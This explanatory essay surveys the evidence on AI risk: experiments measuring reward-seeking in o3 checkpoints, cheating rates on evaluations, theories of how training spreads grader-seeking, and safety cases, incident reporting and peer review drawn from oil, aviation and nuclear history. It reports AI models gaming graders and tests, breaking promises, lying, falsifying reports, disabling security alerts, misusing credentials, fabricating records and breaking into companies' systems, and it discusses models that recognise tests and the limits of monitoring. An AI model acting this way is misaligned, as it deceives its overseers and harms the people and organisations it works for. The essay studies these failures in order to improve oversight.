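Researchers experimenting on a present AI system can change one thing, keep the rest the same and run events again, which no historian can do with the Baruch Plan. But tests are artificial, and models increasingly recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For this behaviour, the result contradicts the common assumption that a model behaves better when it spots a test. Models that did better in the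 tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore useful for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often a failure would happen.

Experiments also involve an analogy. Biologists study animals as stand-ins for the systems they want to understand, and can compare the two. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that safety researchers cannot do this with the dangerous future models that concern them, because nobody has built those models yet. Experiments on today's models give direct evidence about those models, but applying the results to later models requires an analogy, though a much closer one than the analogy to nuclear weapons.

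Incident records show what happens to real users outside tests, and can reveal failures that no researcher had thought to look for. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* mentions a model that filed a fabricated homicide tip with the police. The main weakness is under-reporting, since somebody has to notice a failure and then decide to publish it. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. The number of reported incidents can rise because models get worse, people use them more or monitoring improves. Incident records can show that a failure happens, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many tasks went well.

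Mathematical models can show what follows from a set of assumptions, even for systems that nobody has built. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes each training environment by how often it rewards each action in each situation. People judging an agent might reward it for finishing a task in some situations and for stopping in others. An automated scorer that checks only whether the task was finished would reward finishing in every situation. Researchers can then restate the vague worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose as a difference between two sets of reward frequencies, which they can try to measure. But correct algebra does not show that the model's assumptions are true.

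People can't fit a prediction to the result if they write it down beforehand. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models to have more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured the effect on all 24. In a contest, outsiders predicted some of the side effects before the researchers released the data. The best entry scored 0.36, where 0 meant no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. But it had left 672 predictions blank. The organiser had intended blanks to count as predictions of no effect, and under that rule the same entry scored 0.28 and came fifth. People who want to use a prediction as evidence therefore need to write down the scoring rule beforehand too. The low scores are also a reason to doubt confident claims about how a trait will spread through a model.

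A trial of the proposed safeguard is the only one of the five that directly tests the final step of the argument, from "this will go wrong" to "this rule would prevent it". The startup Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. According to Booth, Goodfire then added a probe, a small program that detects patterns associated with cheating inside a model, and used it to penalise the models during training. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it was testing its own method and has tried it only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones. A trial can also mislead if it tests the safeguard only against failures its designers had in mind.

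### Two versions of an old warning

Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may pursue the purpose people put into it rather than the one they intended. Experiments can test this, but the warning covers two failures. In literal-mindedness, the machine misinterprets what people meant. In proxy pursuit, it interprets their intent correctly but optimizes a measure of it instead.

Two different faults in the system running Wiener's bottle factory could bankrupt it. A system that followed instructions literally would keep making bottles because it lacked the information that the owner wanted to sell them. A system that pursued a proxy would have that information, but would keep making bottles because its training had rewarded a high bottle count. A fuller instruction would probably help the first system, but it would do little for the second because it would add no information the system lacked.

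The evidence on literal-mindedness is mixed, and the failure seems to be declining. One test used logic bugs, where software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. The rules are often unwritten, so a reviewer has to work out what the programmer intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the code for 21 known bugs. Without help, the model found 11. When the researchers told it the rule each piece of code should follow, it found 20. Evidently, it had missed most of the other 10 because it had not worked out the rule.

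Newer models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs without being told the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement came from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On nine bugs that no model could recall, the same three models found none, one and five. Inferring a programmer's intention is easier to score than inferring a customer's, and it may also be easier to do.

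Misreadings also happen in ordinary work. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to OpenAI, the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Most new employees would have guessed that the user just wanted less chatter.

Other cases count against literal-mindedness as the explanation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asked an OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It had understood the request but did not follow it. This is one hand-picked example, but the paper also presents a way to measure the tendency.

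### Measuring whether a model serves its grader

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that pursues its grader's approval is a "reward-seeker". As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically, so observers can't tell them apart by watching what they do.

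Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and papers. These described what the grader rewarded and what some other party preferred, and the two always conflicted. In one set, for example, the grader liked double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership liked single ones.
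2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The "grader gap" is how often the model does something when it believes the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, minus how often it does so when it believes the reverse. If a model used double quotation marks 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

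The parties' preferences had to conflict. In early trials the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user. The documents also never described an AI acting on anyone's preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from one run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They made 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three coding-style habits and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early one did. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

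That comparison raises the likelihood ratio considerably, because if the later checkpoints had merely been better at absorbing documents, they should also have become more responsive to users and to the law. However, the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

The most striking results are about honesty. In one test, a supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool, but the model could finish its coding task only by using it. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. The table gives the share of cases in which each copy broke its promise:

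| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, shows that the late model was already breaking the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behavior changed greatly when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, and it then mostly kept its word. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

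To check the method on known cases, the researchers built three models: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one habit of style, the first model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The second model's gap was 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

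Højmark and colleagues note that they studied one training run, mostly on short tasks, and had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably. They also note that these checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that OpenAI's finished models receive. The results are strong evidence that this run made this model more attentive to its grader, but much weaker evidence about models from other companies or about finished products.

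### Results that count against pursuit of a proxy

In December 2026, vigji, a participant in an AI safety course, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no effect. This was one student's project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result might only mean that the documents had not worked properly. Still, a negative result has to count against the claim at least a little if a positive one would have supported it.

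Rates of cheating also vary too much between models for cheating to be an inevitable result of training. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, put them through 25 scenarios in which they could get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

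The high scores are better evidence than the low ones, because a model that cheats in most scenarios is clearly willing to cheat. A model that rarely cheats may be honest, or it may have recognised the test and worked out that honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues observed a model reasoning this way when it said it should side with users because graders would reward that. A low score is therefore weak evidence against reward-seeking if the model can recognise the test, and better evidence if it can't.

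An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the habit can be strong but confined to certain situations. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that the resulting model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For instance, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that they would grade its answer and made a grader clearly visible.

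This counts against the broad claim that a model trained on bad measures will try to score well on them everywhere, but it supports the narrower claim that the model will do so wherever it thinks it is being scored. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also takes a middle position. It describes current AIs as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, but as still somewhat incoherent in doing so.

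### Why training might spread the habit

No developer asks for a reward-seeker, so a theory has to explain how the habit of thinking about the grader could spread without anyone rewarding it directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts a task 100 times. In 20 attempts it thinks about what the grader will check, and 12 of those succeed. In the other 80 it just works on the task, and 40 succeed. If training strengthens whatever the model did in the 52 successful attempts, the habit rises from 20 per cent of attempts to 23 per cent (12 out of 52). Each round multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.2, much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would, so after ten rounds it reaches about 61 per cent.

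Real training adjusts a model's weights rather than copying whole attempts, but the same principle applies. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads according to how strongly it correlates with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. In a simple simulation, traits that correlated with good answers became more common even though the reward did not measure them, and traits that correlated with bad answers became rarer. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

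Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, using the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. An earlier mathematical sketch, *Physics of RL*, suggests why. Only one task strengthens a trick that helps on that task alone, but thinking about the grader may help on all of them, so every task can strengthen it if what the model learns on one carries over to others.

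This would be an awkward result for developers, because adding variety is a standard way to stop a model from learning the wrong lesson. For example, a game-playing program that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run right. Moving the coin corrects that, but it would not correct a program that had learned to work out what its score depends on.

Variety in training should favour any strategy that works widely, not only reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Honestly trying to do what the user asked is another general strategy. The theory predicts that reward-seeking will win only if it scores better on average, which happens when graders have faults to exploit. *Physics of RL* also assumes that a model's skill at ordinary work has no effect on its skill at reward-seeking,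 which the paper says is probably unrealistic.

The o3 results came before Apollo's framework, so they cannot count as one of its successful predictions. The theory and the experiment are also not fully independent, because Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research worked on both. In a better test, researchers would give several copies of a small model the same amount of training, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and would write down the difference they expected before starting.

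In Wiener's old warning, the fault lay in the instruction the factory owner wrote. In the experiments, nobody told the late o3 checkpoint to please its grader, and some of its instructions were to do the opposite. A company can therefore state its purpose perfectly and still get the wrong behaviour because it wrote the scoring program carelessly. The experiments also replace the warning's "may" with conditions that people can check, such as how far training has gone, what the grader rewards and whether the model thinks it is being graded.

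### When nobody can run the test

Some claims cannot be tested directly, such as the claim that a country would recover after an AI system permanently escaped human control. But people can often test parts of such a claim. OpenAI uses AI agents to provoke rare failures in closed settings and checks whether its safeguards detect and contain them. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such tests examine the early steps of the mechanism, which leaves less for an analogy to support.

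For the rest, the decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million, the loss would be $80 million, and the company puts the chance of the loss at 1 per cent. The threshold is 1.25 per cent, so the company would not take the precaution. An analogy with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the company's estimate to about 1.5 per cent, which is enough to change the decision.

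If the loss were $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.1 per cent, and the company should take the precaution with or without the analogy. If it were $10 million, the threshold would be 10 per cent, far above any probability the analogy could support. A weak analogy can therefore settle only a close decision. In debates about catastrophe, the size of the possible loss usually matters far more than any similarity to past events.

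The case for caution is stronger when a loss can't be undone, because a company that waits can still go ahead later. In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn criticises a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread first and then pass laws against any harms that appeared. Littlejohn thinks this treats society like software that can be patched. He follows Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, in arguing that things are easier to break than to repair, so the burden of proof should fall on the innovator.

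Delay can also do permanent damage. Marc Andreessen says that people will die if AI is slowed, although his essay is a political argument and contains no evidence about how likely that harm is. A patient can die waiting for a better medicine, so a fair comparison has to count irreversible losses on both sides. The formula is also open to abuse, because its threshold approaches zero as L grows. Someone who imagines a large enough disaster can then use any resemblance to justify any precaution. Even where nobody can test the outcome, it is reasonable to ask anyone making the argument to name a mechanism that no known fact about the AI system rules out.

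Within those limits, an analogy can justify a temporary precaution that has few drawbacks and is likely to produce better evidence. A company might give a new agent to a few hundred customers for three months, record every failure and then decide again. The same analogy would not justify a permanent ban, whose drawbacks would continue even if the two cases turn out not to be alike. It would be an even worse reason to remove an existing safeguard, because the company may not learn it was wrong until an accident happens.

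## Turning a lesson into a design requirement

"AI companies should prove that their systems are safe, as oil companies do" is a lesson from history, but it is too vague to serve as a design requirement. Turning it into one takes seven steps:

1. **State what the old practice did, and for whom.** A practice that protected workers may do nothing for customers.
2. **Find out whether it worked there.** Many industries keep practices that nobody has tested.
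3. **List the conditions it relied on.** These include who had power over whom, as well as the technology.
4. **Rewrite it for AI.** Where a condition is missing, the new version has to supply it or manage without it.
5. **Set a measurable test of success.** The number of documents that a company produces doesn't count.
6. **Try it on a small scale.** The trial needs a comparison, such as a similar team that works the old way.
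7. **Fix in advance what would lead to its withdrawal.** People who have built a career on a practice seldom notice that it has stopped working.

Safety cases are a good place to try this because they have a long record in other industries and AI companies have begun to write similar documents.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

British nuclear sites and chemical plants were already writing similar documents by 6 July 1988, when a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Earlier that day, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and sealed the gap with a metal plate. That evening, the other pump failed. The night shift had not seen the permit recording the missing valve, so they started the first pump, and gas escaped and exploded. A neighbouring platform kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline while Piper Alpha burned.

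Until then, government inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. One had visited Piper Alpha that June without noticing that staff often ignored the permit system. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that such inspections were too superficial to test how well a company managed safety. He recommended requiring operators to make the argument that their own platforms were safe.

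Each operator had to identify everything that could cause a major accident on its platform. It had to show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and that workers would have a refuge where they could survive a fire until they escaped. The operator submitted this safety case to a regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and from late 1995 no British platform could operate unless the regulator had accepted its case. The practice was therefore meant to protect the people on the platform by requiring the operator to convince the regulator.

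### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. This is weaker evidence that safety cases work than it sounds, because such disasters were already rare. British offshore production began in 1967, and there had been one in about 21 years. If safety cases made no difference and such disasters happen at random at that average rate, the chance of none in the 31 years after 1995 is e^(−31/21), or about 23 per cent. If the true average was one in fifty years, the chance is 54 per cent.

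Serious oil and gas leaks are more common than disasters, so they are easier to count. They fell by more than half between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, but North Sea production fell by more than half too. The regulator also began its full record of leaks only in late 1992, so there is almost no data from before safety cases to compare it with. Operators had already made other changes by then, including one required by a 1989 rule of the old, detailed kind, which made them fit emergency valves that could shut off the pipelines feeding a fire.

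Inspectors visited nearly 100 offshore platforms between 2004 and 2007 and found widespread weaknesses in maintenance, although the regulator had accepted a safety case for every platform. When Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, reviewed the literature in 2011, she found plenty of advice on writing safety cases but very little research on whether they work. The offshore record is good enough to justify trying safety cases elsewhere, but not relying on them.

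### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a pipe at about 400°C. That danger had existed since the 1960s, but the aircraft's recent safety case did not identify it.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) names those responsible for the safety case: the manufacturer BAE Systems, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ as the independent adviser. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open when it handed over its work. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the verdict that it was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for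 30 years, so they treated the work as a tick-box exercise.

The review concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since anyone who examined the aircraft could have seen a hot pipe close to fuel. But it only partly defends the use of safety cases. If they work only when skilled people already doubt that the system is safe, they will be least useful in the complacent organisations that most need them.

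Haddon-Cave later spoke at a conference marking 25 years since Piper Alpha. In that talk, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), he complained of "paper safety", with safety cases that were too long, obscurely written, routinely outsourced and lacking input from the people who operated the equipment. He wanted them to be short and written in-house, and to be renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted more people to ask "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?"

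The Nimrod also lacked the kind of outside regulator that Cullen had given the oil industry, one that could refuse a safety case. The Ministry of Defence flew the aircraft, commissioned its safety case and approved it.

| What a safety case relies on | Offshore oil | Nimrod | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know how the system can fail | Mostly | Yes, but the case missed it | Only in part |
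| The people who run the system write the case | Usually | No, a contractor wrote most of it | Yes |
| An outsider can refuse to accept it | Yes | No | Usually not |
| The reader can check the evidence | Yes, by visiting | Yes, by examining the aircraft | As far as the company allows |
| The system stays as the case describes it | For years, with revisions | For years, though it was ageing | For months at most |

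### Anthropic's risk reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made one of the first full attempts at a safety argument for "frontier" models, the most capable models of the day. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

By August 2026 the argument had grown to a 186-page report, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with the systems of an organisation using it from "very low" to "low", because its models had attacked outside computers during tests. Anthropic at least changed its rating in response to new evidence, whereas the Nimrod team never revised its assumption of safety.

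Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do. Four further claims support that one, and the first appeals to experience with earlier Anthropic models. The Nimrod team also reasoned from a good record, but theirs was for the same type of aircraft, which had flown for 30 years. Anthropic's argument is weaker in that respect because its record comes from earlier models. However, Anthropic also cites its tests of the new models and an examination of how it trained them.

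The report lists its limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes a review by Claude, but this is a poor substitute for an outside review when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

Numbered claims make an argument easier to check, but only if somebody knows how to test them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An oil company can calculate how far a gas fire will spread, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation to test a claim that misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

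### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cotra, has reviewed several of these arguments. After reading an unredacted draft and interviewing staff, METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report in March 2026 and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly but that some of the reasoning was weak.

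That May, METR (2026) went further in reviewing Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. The reviewers objected that the sample was small and the questions coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including their own tests, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

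The October 2026 review is a harder test of whether an outsider can check such an argument, because the reviewers had little except the argument itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

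Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that the public version left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

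An outsider could therefore find out which part of the argument supported the conclusion, which was the most useful result. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion may no longer hold when Anthropic releases a better model, even if its safeguards get no worse. But the reviewers could not tell from a written report whether its evidence was complete. A reader of the public version was worse off and would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

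A few weeks later, a review with more access produced a sharper disagreement. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for automated research at roughly double the pace of progress before AI sped up the work. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The October and November reviews covered different claims, so access may not be the only reason for the difference. The threshold also helped, because reviewers can dispute whether progress has doubled much more precisely than whether risk is low.

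Other people could not check METR's work in turn. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's accompanying report on the pace of the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made checking harder but said the details could help other companies speed up. The worry is reasonable, but oil regulators rarely face it, because describing a fire wall doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous platform. METR did secure the right to say when redactions had removed something important to its conclusions.

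Preparing for a reviewer can also be useful in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Staff discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed, and a fourth case, while gathering material to share with METR.

### Writing the requirement

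These reviews suggest how to rewrite the practice. Suppose a company wants to let an AI agent change its internal software without a person approving each change. It could adopt a requirement with these terms:

- The team that runs the agent writes the case in no more than 20 pages. Under each claim, it gives the evidence and a result that would prove the claim wrong.
- A reviewer whom the team neither chooses nor pays sees all the evidence, and the agent cannot start until that reviewer accepts the case.
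- The case names the claims that depend on the agent's limited abilities.
- Permission lapses after three months, or at once if the company changes the model or gives it new tools.

The page limit follows Haddon-Cave's advice, and the power to refuse comes from the offshore regime. The last two terms are additions for AI, because an AI system, unlike an oil platform, can become more capable between inspections.

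The company can test the reviewer by having somebody outside the team insert ten mistakes, such as a miscounted survey or a test that nobody ran, into a practice case. The reviewer passes by finding at least eight. A reviewer who catches only half of all flaws would pass by luck about 5 per cent of the time. This test doesn't show whether the agent is safe, so the case should also include a countable prediction, such as fewer than one unauthorised change in 10,000 tasks, and staff should compare it with the logs.

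As a trial, the company could require safety cases from a randomly chosen half of the teams that use such agents, while the other teams keep the existing review. After six months it can compare how many serious mistakes each group's agents made and how much work the safety cases took. Serious mistakes may be too rare to show a difference between the groups, so the company should also count the smaller failures that precede them.

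The terms for dropping the practice need as much care. The company might drop it if reviewers fail the planted-flaw test twice in a row, or if a year of cases leads to no change in any agent. A year without changes could be a sign of paper safety, or it could mean that the agents were already well designed. The planted flaws help to tell which. Dropping the practice should also end the permissions that it supported. Otherwise, the agents would keep running with no check at all.

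Companies find it hard to keep such promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's rules for handling dangerous models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, covers campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the policy's third version abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi adds that the company can change the policy at any time and promises only to "work towards a practice of" outside review.

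Amodei has a point, because a threshold chosen two years ago may measure the wrong thing. But if a company can rewrite a condition after failing to meet it, the condition doesn't constrain the company. As a compromise, the company could revise a threshold only between trials, and only if it publishes its reasons and somebody who doesn't benefit from the release agrees.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

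In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same hill for the same reason. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a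 year and sends out warnings about the hazards it finds.

Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* offers the airlines' safety record as a lesson for AI. It is hard to say how much of that record is due to incident reports. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also made airlines install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, which would have prevented many such accidents even without the reports. Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that existing data showed 85 serious close calls between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years.

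California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. It reproduces only some of the conditions that helped aviation:

| Condition | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The state's emergency office, while the attorney general brings penalties |
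| Protection for those who report | Usually no penalty for an honest mistake | Protection for some employees who raise concerns, but no waiver for the company |
| Near misses | The main purpose | Mostly excluded, since three of the four categories require actual harm |
| Who reports | Thousands of pilots, controllers and mechanics | Mainly a handful of companies |
| Warnings to others | Alerts, and a searchable public database | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

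The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it too defines those incidents mainly by harm that has already happened.

Anthropic published the four break-ins by Claude, although they probably fell outside California's definition because nobody was hurt and Claude had not set out to deceive its developer. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation but had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Any other developer using that partner's tests needed a warning within days, as the airline pilots did in 1974.

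An AI version of NASA's aviation reporting system would send near misses to a body that cannot punish anyone, waive penalties for prompt and honest reports, and pass warnings to every developer. Anonymity would be hard to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier companies that engineers could often guess whose model a report described. People who file reports would therefore have to rely more on protection from penalties. Another aviation principle would be easier to copy. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation says that aviation investigators look for causes to prevent a recurrence and do not assign blame.

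A regulator could measure success by taking failures it knows about from other sources, such as court records, and checking what share of them companies had reported. A rise in the total number of reports would be ambiguous, though in the first year it would probably be a good sign.

### Peer review in nuclear power

Nuclear companies went beyond sharing reports and began to inspect one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* cites polls showing that American support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. One company's accident had hurt them all, so in December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from one company to review another's plants.

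David Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, recommends it as a model for AI. In a KPBS interview, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he says it was informal and non-binding at first. In the Los Angeles Times, he credits its success to keeping learning separate from punishment: the institute studied risks and left punishing companies to the government. He also thinks it worked because the industry supplied its best experts. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though the government had also tightened its own rules after the accident.

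The institute relied on conditions that AI lacks. Most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer could not use knowledge gained at another company's plant to take its customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and Victor expects few of them to lend out their best staff. He suggests hiring engineers who worry about AI and paying them well, which might solve the problem of expertise but not the problem of trade secrets.

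The institute also had a government regulator behind it. The institute's reviewers criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Their criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned in 1987 that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. Victor himself worries that the American government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene in AI. A peer review scheme for AI should therefore specify who can stop a company that ignores the reviewers.

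### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two groups of scholars have also drawn opposite lessons from Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved it.

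Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on this case. He expected accidents, even under flawless management, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can interact in ways nobody expected or can see, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power.

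In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found constant training, backups for important tasks and a habit of discussing small errors. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Their work became known as high reliability theory. Someone who accepts the theory would point out that the same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at a reactor in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer had asked for new instructions, but they never reached Three Mile Island.

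Both accounts are accurate, and both theories can explain away bad news. If a complex system has run safely for 40 years, a follower of Perrow can say that its accident is still to come. If a reliable organisation has an accident, the other side can say that it was not really reliable. For AI, however, they recommend different things:

| Design question | Normal accident theory | High reliability theory |
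|---|---|---|
| Should agents share tools and messages? | Keep them apart, even at some loss of usefulness | Allow it, with clear responsibility and regular drills |
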